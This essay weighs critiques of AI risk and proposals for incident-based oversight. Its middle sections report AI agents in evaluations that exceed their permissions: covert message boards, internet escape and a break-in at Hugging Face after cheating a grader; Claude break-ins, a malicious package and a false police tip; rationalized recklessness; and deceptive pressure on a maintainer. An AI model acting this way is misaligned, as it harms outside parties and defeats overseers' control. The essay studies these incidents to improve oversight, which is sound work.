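Couldry starts from the September essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitted that reading the models' reasoning was becoming a less reliable check on them. Couldry thinks this alone should be enough to stop development. Pachocki proposed only to pace it, and Couldry seizes on one of his reasons, that recursive self-improvement "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier." To Couldry, this shows a scientist describing a danger to everyone while treating his company's place in the race as fixed. (Pachocki did also say that OpenAI would hold back on its own if it had to.)

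From there the argument runs:

1. Companies develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost entirely for profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency.
2. These ends conflict with a tolerable human life, and even with human survival.
3. So AI that serves them will be misaligned with human life, even if engineers learn to make models do exactly as they are told.

The first premise is a fair description of the leading labs. The second needs more support than Couldry gives it, because profit and human welfare often coincide. A company that sells a good antibiotic makes money by curing people. Profit and welfare diverge when a sale harms someone other than the buyer and the seller.

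Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can add $50 billion to its value by rushing out a model, and that rushing raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The owners' expected loss is about $10 billion, so on paper they come out $40 billion ahead. The expected loss to humanity is 80 million lives. The figures are invented, but owners' interests can conflict with humanity's in this way without anyone wishing harm.

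Unlike a factory owner, who can live upstream of the pollution, the owners of an AI company would die with everyone else. Greed alone therefore doesn't explain well why they take the risk. They must also think that the danger is small, that someone else would build the technology anyway, or that they would survive. The novelist Arundhati Roy suspects the last. In *Apocalypse Now and Then*, Roy (2026) writes that the industry's "oligarchs" believe their extinction story at least enough to have built bunkers stocked with water, food and ammunition.

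Couldry also overstates his case when he calls the industry's drive "always aligned to optimizing profit." He himself reports that, about three weeks after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. He could answer that releasing a dangerous model would have cost OpenAI more than the delay, but if both releasing a model and withholding it count as maximizing profit, no decision could count against his claim. He makes a more modest and stronger point when he doubts that a company would make the same choice on the eve of a $2 trillion stock market flotation.

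### Disagreement on the left

Jacobin alone has published several left-wing views of AI risk. Two months before Couldry's essay, it published Richard Seymour's argument that the extinction story is a fantasy and that models don't have goals. Couldry writes that models are getting better at hiding the values that guide them. If Seymour is right, there are no such values to hide, and Couldry has taken a metaphor literally. Couldry could give up that evidence and keep most of his argument, since a company can do plenty of damage with a machine that has no goals.

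Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, replied to Seymour's essay a day later. Phillips quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game. The post is much harsher than Seymour's essay, where he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Phillips concedes that people have heard many false alarms, from overpopulation to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole. But he uses "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to argue that false alarms do not rule out a real danger.

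Phillips then points to people who worry about AI but don't sell it, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who fears for the banking system. These examples show that not all such worry is marketing, but they are evidence of a risk well short of extinction, as Phillips more or less admits.

Roy instead thinks the executives believe the warnings and also benefit from them. She notes that they did not rally behind Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after opposing its work on vision technology for American drones. The comparison is suggestive, though it involves a different company and decade. Rezgar Akrawi, whose view is closer to Couldry's, calls losing control of AI "just the tip of the iceberg" in *The silent bomb* (2026) and worries more about companies steering the attention and behavior of billions of people.

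In February 2026, Kagan-Kans complained in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) that the left as a movement refused to engage seriously with the technology. By the autumn that was less true, and Couldry himself seems to have changed his position. According to Bruns's notes on Couldry's October 2025 keynote in Bremen, *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Couldry complained that debate focused on "faraway and possibly unattainable visions" of general AI instead of what corporate AI was doing to everyday life, but a year later he was defending the people who feared such systems.

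### An older comparison

The comparison between capitalism and a misaligned machine predates Couldry. In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that people who say they fear AI mostly have "fears about capitalism." People usually quote the line to suggest that fears of AI are misplaced.

The journalist Garrison Lovely drew the opposite lesson in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of a 2024 Jacobin issue on AI. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his summary of the piece, he says that when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, "it's not exactly reassuring." He argues that if societies already struggle to restrain companies that pursue profit at any cost, they should expect more trouble from something more capable and more single-minded. He also thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable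 thing in existence, and that shutting it down might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because companies are made of people, who can refuse an order, strike, or resign and publicly explain why, as Coxon did. A company staffed mostly by AI systems would lack that check. Lovely describes a compliant general AI as capitalists' dream worker, which needs no wages and will never join a union.

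He has since written a book about this, *Obsolete*. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) says he treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. The reviewer offers a small example from a friend, a software engineer who has come to dread his colleagues asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude solves the problem, usually within minutes, but it bothers the engineer that nobody regards him as an authority any more.

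### What the companies take

Couldry calls today's commercial AI "predatory on human life." The most dramatic form of this predation is the threat to survival, and the most obvious is companies taking almost everything people have written, drawn or recorded to train their models.

He and Ulises Mejias, another communication scholar, have called such taking "data colonialism" for almost a decade. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They count the content among these assets, along with the land and natural resources that data centers use. The historian Quinn Slobodian objects that this is ordinary capitalism and that "colonialism" should be used only as a loose metaphor. Couldry and Mejias agree with him that capitalism still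 orders the world, which means much of the disagreement is about how broadly to apply a historical term.

In the Bremen keynote, Couldry extended the charge from what people have made to how they think. When someone uses a chatbot to develop an idea, Bruns reports, their questions and revisions also become training data. Meanwhile, employers begin to treat AI use as a core skill, and workers have to keep correcting its poor output. According to the publisher's description, *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026) makes the same case at book length, covering work, education and the arts, and warns against "ever greater cognitive dependence on business products."

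The writer Cory Doctorow, another critic of the tech industry, makes one of the sharpest objections to the complaint about content. In *Unpermissioned research* (2026), he argues that even capitalism's critics have fallen into "property talk." If privacy were property, Facebook could say that its users had traded theirs for a free service. In an October interview with Jacobin, *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he argued that ever stronger copyright would not save anyone from ChatGPT.

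Doctorow has a point. If the wrong is taking property without paying, then paying corrects it, and the richest companies can most easily afford to pay. An illustrator who was paid fairly for her old drawings could still lose her job to a model trained on them. The origin of the training data also does not affect the danger Coxon described, since a model trained only on licensed books could escape its makers' control just as easily.

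### Two meanings of one word

Pachocki and Hubinger call an AI system misaligned when it does not pursue what its makers intend, whereas Couldry's "deeper misalignment problem" is that the system may do exactly what its makers intend.

Nick Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, can illustrate both. An advanced AI instructed to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips, including people. The owner never wanted this, so the machine has failed him. If the owner did want the town's water, land and electricity for his paperclips, and the machine got them for him, the engineers would call it a success, but the people of the town would still have to leave.

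Couldry switches between the two meanings with little warning. His evidence comes from Pachocki, who is worried about models that deceive OpenAI, but his conclusion is about what OpenAI wants. The step is legitimate if he means that competition makes companies build systems they can't yet control, which is a claim about what causes technical misalignment. The claim that AI would harm people even under perfect control is separate, and evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other.

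### An obedient model and a ruthless firm

A model that always does exactly what its owner wants could still cause harm if the owner cares only about money. Volkswagen's diesel software, which worked as intended, is a fairly close precedent. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained code that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

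In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy simply by working as intended. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at a public university in California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was highly productive but too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. Winner attributed these effects to the machine's efficiency, not to any flaw in it.

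Butterick fears the same for whole economies, in which people who lose their economic importance also lose their political influence. He adds that the US government got 84 percent of its 2023 revenue from income and payroll taxes, so mass unemployment would cut its revenue just as more people needed its help.

This case supports Couldry's claim about a tolerable life, but it gives much weaker support to his claim about survival, because even a ruthless owner normally wants customers and wants to live. Butterick himself compares literal extinction to a lightning strike and compares the slow economic damage to a cancer.

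But some people in the industry seem less concerned about humanity's survival than one would hope. Lovely's 2024 essay opens with Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist." It also quotes reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, who said that "we should not resist succession" by AI. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would not protect people if the owner sincerely believed that.

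### An uncontrollable model in a public laboratory

In the reverse case, a public laboratory with no shareholders builds a superintelligence for the common good, but its scientists make a mistake and the system pursues something they never intended. Nothing is wrong here by Couldry's diagnosis, yet everything Coxon and Hubinger fear could still happen.

Public ownership has not prevented disasters of this sort before. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was not run for profit, accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the truth was not officially acknowledged until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

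The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticizes socialists for the related habit of treating technology as "a neutral kit to be dropped into better institutions." A public laboratory that trained its models as OpenAI does would be just as uncertain about what they had learned. Unless its government rushed it, the laboratory might have more time to investigate, which would be a real advantage.

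Public ownership can also bring the profit motive back. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the equity of the leading AI companies for a sovereign wealth fund. A government that paid for hospitals out of AI dividends would find it harder to order a pause.

So solving one problem doesn't solve the other. If there were a 60 percent chance that engineers learn to control superintelligence, and an independent 60 percent chance that whoever controls it uses it decently, the chance of both would be 36 percent. Completely solving only one of the problems would raise that to 60 percent.

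### Separating the problems

In August, a month before Coxon resigned, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for separating AI's technological problems from the problems of capitalism. *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) classifies a model's tendency to mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks as a technological problem, and treats who benefits from AI and who pays for its electricity as questions about incentives.

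They imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give her more time to listen to her patients, or her practice's managers could give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

The distinction is useful but doesn't always hold. Sanders and Schneier list flattery as a technological problem because models tell users what they want to hear, but they also explain that developers choose to train models this way to please users, which is an incentive. Much of technical alignment may be similarly mixed. Companies have a strong commercial reason to stop misbehavior that customers can see, but less reason to look for misbehavior that nobody has noticed.

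Sanders and Schneier also disagree with Couldry about what to do. Couldry thinks the evidence in Pachocki's essay should stop development. Sanders and Schneier say the goal should be to steer AI toward public benefit rather than to slow it, and they regard pauses, moratoria on data centers and government screening of models as answers to the wrong question. Their evidence that different incentives produce different technology is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers, using hydropower and properly licensed data.

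Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model without taking other people's work. But it is less capable than the most powerful systems, so it cannot show whether public builders would handle a dangerous one any better. The case against slowing down also depends on the technology being controllable.

### States race too

Sanders and Schneier present China as having a different political and economic system, whose developers give away smaller and cheaper models. But DeepSeek, the best known of those developers, grew out of a hedge fund, and Sanders and Schneier themselves acknowledge that China may be seeking national influence, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds.

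China is a harder case for Couldry, though he does address it. He includes national economic competition among the ends that distort AI, and in Bremen he spoke of a "geopolitics of capture" that included both China and the United States. Akrawi likewise blames rivalry between major powers as well as between corporations. But "capitalism" is not a very accurate name for a problem that includes states competing for power. The Soviet Union competed in this way without shareholders, and had built about 40,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s.

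The same history is somewhat encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and then to cut them deeply, without first settling their argument about capitalism. But they needed ways to check on each other, and counting missiles is easier than inspecting AI training in a data center.

### What would stop the race

Couldry says that Coxon and Robinson resigned because they no longer believed the companies took the risks seriously. That isn't quite right for Coxon, who said that people at Anthropic took the stakes seriously but were racing anyway because they expected worse from their rivals.

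Coxon's actual complaint supports Couldry's argument better than Couldry's version of it does. A company could replace careless people with careful ones, but if careful people race too, the pressure must come from their situation. *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, the first chapter of *Why We Fear AI*, makes the general argument that a company's will is an odd kind of will, since no chief executive "is properly free to will otherwise." OpenAI's decision to pull a model suggests that executives have some freedom, but Coxon's claim about conduct requires only that they have too little and that competition will gradually reduce it.

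The two men still propose different remedies. Coxon wants the racers to agree to slow down and governments to enforce the agreement, and his plan leaves the companies in private hands. Couldry wants a new "social contract" that puts social and planetary values before profit, and in Bremen he called for consumers and citizens to mobilize because governments alone could not be relied on. Phillips wants organized labor and state regulation to work together as a "pincer movement." Sanders and Schneier would tax profits, enforce antitrust law, charge companies for their environmental damage, and make boards answer to more than their majority shareholders.

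Some of these measures would do little to discourage racing. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion if it races and $4 billion if it holds back. A 50 percent tax on profits reduces those figures to $5 billion and $2 billion, so racing still pays better. The tax raises money that a government could share out, which may be reason enough to have it. To change the company's decision, the government would have to charge for the racing itself. If the company had to pay for $8 billion of expected damage to others, racing would earn it only $2 billion, less than the $4 billion from holding back. But no court could collect damages for extinction, so for the worst case a government would need rules in advance.

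Antitrust law could make an AI slowdown harder to achieve. Breaking up a dominant company reduces its power over everyone else, but it also creates more competitors, all of which would have to join the slowdown for it to work.

| Remedy | Obedient model, ruthless firm | Uncontrollable model, public laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown | Delays the harm | Gives scientists time to find the fault, if it binds public laboratories too |
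| Better alignment methods | No help, since the model already obeys | Deals with the fault directly |
| Tax on profits | Spreads the gains | No help |
| Antitrust enforcement | Reduces the firm's power | No help, and could speed up a wider race |
| Public ownership | Changes who gives the orders | No help, since the laboratory is already public |

Couldry's claim of "inevitability" matters most for policy, because if he is right, any slowdown will fail while profit drives the industry. The 1987 Montreal agreement to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer is at least one good counterexample. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. It helped a great deal that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, but the limits worked without an end to capitalism, and the ozone layer is recovering.

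## Oversight based on documented incidents

When governments agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, they had evidence of damage, because British scientists had reported a hole in it over Antarctica two years earlier. Some security experts would like to regulate AI in much the same way, starting with what AI systems have already done and leaving the argument about extinction for later.

Three days after Coxon resigned, Hall asked two security experts about his warning for the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026). One of them, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents." He would not predict the future, and he readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is AI agents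 touching systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security practices may be the more attainable place to start.

Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, sounded less comfortable. Defenders developed their methods against human attackers, who need sleep. She said that 10,000 agents working together are a different kind of opponent, and that a smart and motivated collective will at some point "figure out a way." Both companies had signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* in August, along with Anthropic, Hugging Face and about a hundred other organizations. Both also sell security, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the incidents they refer to are public and readers can check them.

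SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026), published a day earlier, argues that nobody can test an extinction timeline in the near term but that anyone can test a containment plan. It cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, which found that few of the top labs had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. A customer can check that in an afternoon, whereas nobody can check Hubinger's 10 percent. (SecureWorld also misdates the Hugging Face breach to late August. It happened in July, and the ease of catching such a mistake is itself an advantage of arguing from incidents.)

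### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main test had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found unauthorized ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently hoping to find solutions there.

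Those 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved before. The agents also gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first unauthorized message dates from 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this. Their repair happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

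Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Delangue has an interest in this view because his company's business is sharing AI openly, but in this case an outsider did notice the problem first.

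### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs. In each incident, Claude got into a real organization's systems during an exercise built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

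Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of them. Spot checks would probably not have helped. Anthropic's own search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases that the company rated as much less severe than the break-ins and said had minimal impact. Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and worked around restrictions on data. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut live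 web access for its internal evaluations. But Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting one incident "unacceptable," Fortune reported in October. A Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in July.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Roughly how late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face | From about 11 July | Hugging Face first; OpenAI on 19 July | Days for Hugging Face, eight days for OpenAI |
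| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to three months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | Seven months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | Two months, including the time to report it |

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed Claude in their systems, so the lists of known incidents are probably incomplete, particularly for victims with weaker defenses than Hugging Face's.

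### Bad tests or bad models

Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru both blame OpenAI's security for the Hugging Face breach, and in July Anthropic gave a similar explanation of its own cases. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software and setup around a model). This was reasonable, because the exercise was to break into a system, nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had told it that it could not reach the internet.

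*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, supports part of this explanation. It compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with a third set from the UK's AI Security Institute. In all of them, the testers had turned off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented most of the damage.

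On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic partly withdrew its July explanation. Its researchers had replayed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. They edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. Claude acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in whichever way allowed it to continue. It calls this "biased reasoning" and the willingness to continue despite possible harm "recklessness."

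Comparisons between models also suggest that the environment can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same conditions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle in their sandbox.

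The British case is even harder to blame on a faulty setup, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. They recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by a Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognized the deception and refused.

None of these cases establishes that a model has long-term aims of its own. But whether the test or the model was at fault affects which remedy will last. Sealing the test environment protects outsiders during testing. It does much less once the company has released the model, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

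### Learning from near misses

The argument for having regulators act on documented incidents is that investigators can verify that an incident happened, find out who was responsible and tell everyone else how to avoid the next one. They can't do any of this with a forecast of extinction.

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of oversight, and one episode closely resembles the events at OpenAI. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The crash led to a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Crews use it to report near misses, and they usually escape a penalty for honest mistakes.

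OpenAI had a near miss in late May, and the warning did not even spread throughout the company. A shared reporting system might have helped Anthropic too, because Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January and OpenAI's tests were still running in July. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had made the news.

Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that air passengers' risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so there is no reason to expect incident reporting alone to achieve a similar improvement.

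The AI incidents also complicate the claim that investigators can simply verify what happened. Anthropic's July description of the events has held up well, but its explanation of why they happened stood for only 41 days, and the company admits it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. To prevent another incident, finding the cause matters more than recording what happened.

Assigning responsibility can also get in the way of learning. American law bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, partly so that witnesses will talk to investigators. Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture," while a group of state attorneys general has told OpenAI to preserve its records. Victims need someone to hold liable, but an engineer who expects to see her report in court will write less in it. Aviation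 keeps safety investigations separate from liability cases, and an AI regulator would probably have to do the same.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies using AI agents, noted after Anthropic's July disclosure that two such announcements in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern," but added that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That seems right for the end of July. The British and October cases have since made a pattern more plausible, though nearly all of them come from the same two developers. Those two have also searched hardest and published most, so a lab with no reported incidents is not necessarily safe.

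### If the first severe accident is also the last

The main objection to waiting for incidents is that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, there will be no inquiry to learn from. Airlines could learn from the TWA crash because the industry survived it. The objection applies directly to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, since the future systems they fear have no record.

In a framework published in May, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute notes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do after one.

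Records of small accidents can also mislead people about the risk of large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and cut hands have different causes from explosions, so their rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

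The incidents on record could be misleading in a similar way, because a system that concealed its actions well would leave nothing to report. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide what it was doing, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct its actions. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor would also have accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

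How serious the objection is depends on how many smaller accidents of the same kind come first. Suppose there are n of them, and each gives people a chance c of finding the cause and fixing it. The chance that they fix it in time is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If c is 0.3, an invented figure, five warnings give an 83 percent chance, one warning gives 30 percent, and no warnings give zero. The formula also overstates the chance when there are several warnings, because it treats them as independent. A company that overlooks the first warning because its teams don't talk to each other will probably overlook the second for the same reason.

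Reporting and monitoring raise c. Slower progress raises n, because a series of slightly better models gives more opportunities for a small accident than one large jump does. The security experts' program and Coxon's depend on each other, because incidents are useful only if there is time to learn from them before the next model, and a slowdown achieves little if nobody uses the time to look for incidents.

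### A scale for warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to use small incidents as warnings of a large one. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of behavior to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and then sorts the evidence into levels.

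| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Worrying behavior only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behavior |
| 3 | Multiple real incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more kinds of behavior in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
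| 5 | Control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm is widespread |

The paper, published in February, stated that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist." On 6 August, the institute placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at Level 2. All of these cases began in tests but reached real systems, and in each, agents gained unauthorized access.

Level 2 looks a little low by the institute's own definitions. The institute identifies unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in the British case, and three kinds of behavior in a single case is one of the marks of Level 4. It also finds the same enabling conditions and the same fixation on the task at both companies, which sounds like the consistent pattern of Level 3. Perhaps a case has to meet every condition of a level to reach it, which would make the rating defensible. Two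 careful analysts could still disagree by a level or two, so a government would need a stricter rule before attaching consequences to the rating. The rating also predates OpenAI's full report and Anthropic's September revision, both of which made the incidents look worse.

The scale depends on problems escalating in order. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) on the report says loss of control would likely not happen overnight, and quotes Hemingway's line about going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." The scale can measure the gradual phase. Corrective measures no longer work by Level 5, so they have to be taken earlier.

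The February report leaves detailed remedies to later publications. Its levels will have no effect unless someone commits to act when they are reached. Governments could, for example, ban tests with the safeguards off at Level 3 and halt the training of more capable models at Level 4. The companies already respond to incidents in roughly this way, but they set the terms themselves. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training.

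The scale doesn't remove the need for forecasts either. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make this a national security priority. That figure is no easier to verify than anyone else's, and its use suggests that a government can't decide from incidents alone how much to spend on preventing something that hasn't happened.

### Registers, evaluators and auditors

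The cheapest remedy is a public list of incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, has an AI-written summary and covers break-ins at three organizations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a break-in from January. A register that relies on announcements will always have such gaps, and companies that look less carefully for incidents will appear to have better records.

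Mandatory reporting would fill some of the gaps. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured (a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer). The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, as far as anyone has reported. A similar rule in aviation would not have required a United crew to report that it had narrowly missed a mountain.

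Outside evaluators can look for things a company has missed or would rather not find. METR, an evaluation group, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Its earlier review of the OpenAI breach, conducted with Redwood Research, was brief and covered a specific set of questions, as METR acknowledged. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can make narrow redactions to what they publish but cannot otherwise veto it. OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, though it can ask them to delay publication.

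These arrangements are much better than testing only the finished model, which would not have been enough because Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. But both companies invited their evaluators, and a company in trouble could decide not to invite them again.

The outside auditors that Jensen Huang wants would presumably depend on the companies' consent as well, since he sees no need for new laws. Financial auditing once worked in a similar way. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law that made auditors more independent by creating a board to oversee them and barring them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

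An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Accountants have extensive rules, but Guidelight found that few labs had published even a plan for containing an AI agent. An auditor could begin with a modest test, such as staging an escape without telling the security team and timing how long they take to notice. Judging by what happened in July, OpenAI's team would have taken about eight days.

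### What Coxon proposed, and what he left out

Coxon's proposals are closer to the security experts' than the headlines suggested. He told WIRED that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out, although he thought the problem was broader. According to The Washington Times (2026), he also believes these incidents have made what he calls pacing agreements between American labs more viable. Under these agreements, each lab would limit how fast it advances on condition that the others did the same. He does not think the United States is on track to prevent a global race, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities to address that.

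A ban is the only one of these remedies that doesn't need an accident first, but it is also by far the most burdensome. It would delay useful systems along with dangerous ones, and governments would have to verify it abroad. They would also have to define what counts as an improvement, since better software around an unchanged model can make an agent more capable. A temporary ban would also need a condition for ending it, and staged escapes could help here too. Governments might lift the ban once outside inspectors had staged escapes at every leading lab and found that each lab could detect them within minutes and shut the agent down. A failed test would be a very good reason not to build a superintelligence yet, although passing wouldn't prove that anyone could control one.

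In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon did not say what people are supposed to do. She lists what she wanted from him: projects to shut down, emails or screenshots of leaders ignoring warnings, the names of people who should resign, and new legislation. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy" as a result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed no non-public information about the companies' practices.

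Krietzberg's description is accurate, but it weakens Coxon's case less than it seems to, because Coxon objects to the race itself, which the companies conduct in public. Forlini could have turned to the labs themselves for documents. The day before her article, Anthropic had published a long account of its models' misconduct, including the full transcript of the worst case, and OpenAI had already called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot."

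She is on firmer ground about legislation. A temporary ban is a policy, but in the thread it is closer to a suggestion than a plan, and his clearest appeal is to researchers inside the labs. He asked them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind." That is no use to the friend of Forlini's, a local arts reporter, who asked her what to do about the AI apocalypse. (Forlini doesn't think Coxon did more harm than good. She credits him with giving up his shares and with making it easier for others to speak.)

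If the friend's newspaper uses AI agents, she can ask the vendor the questions SecureWorld suggests: whether it has published a plan for an agent that exceeds its permissions, who investigates when one does, and whether it promises to tell its customers. She can also ask her representative in Congress about specific bills, of which there are now several.

### The bills in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Outside evaluation is therefore the remedy with the widest support, and the proposals differ mainly in what they add to it.

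| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
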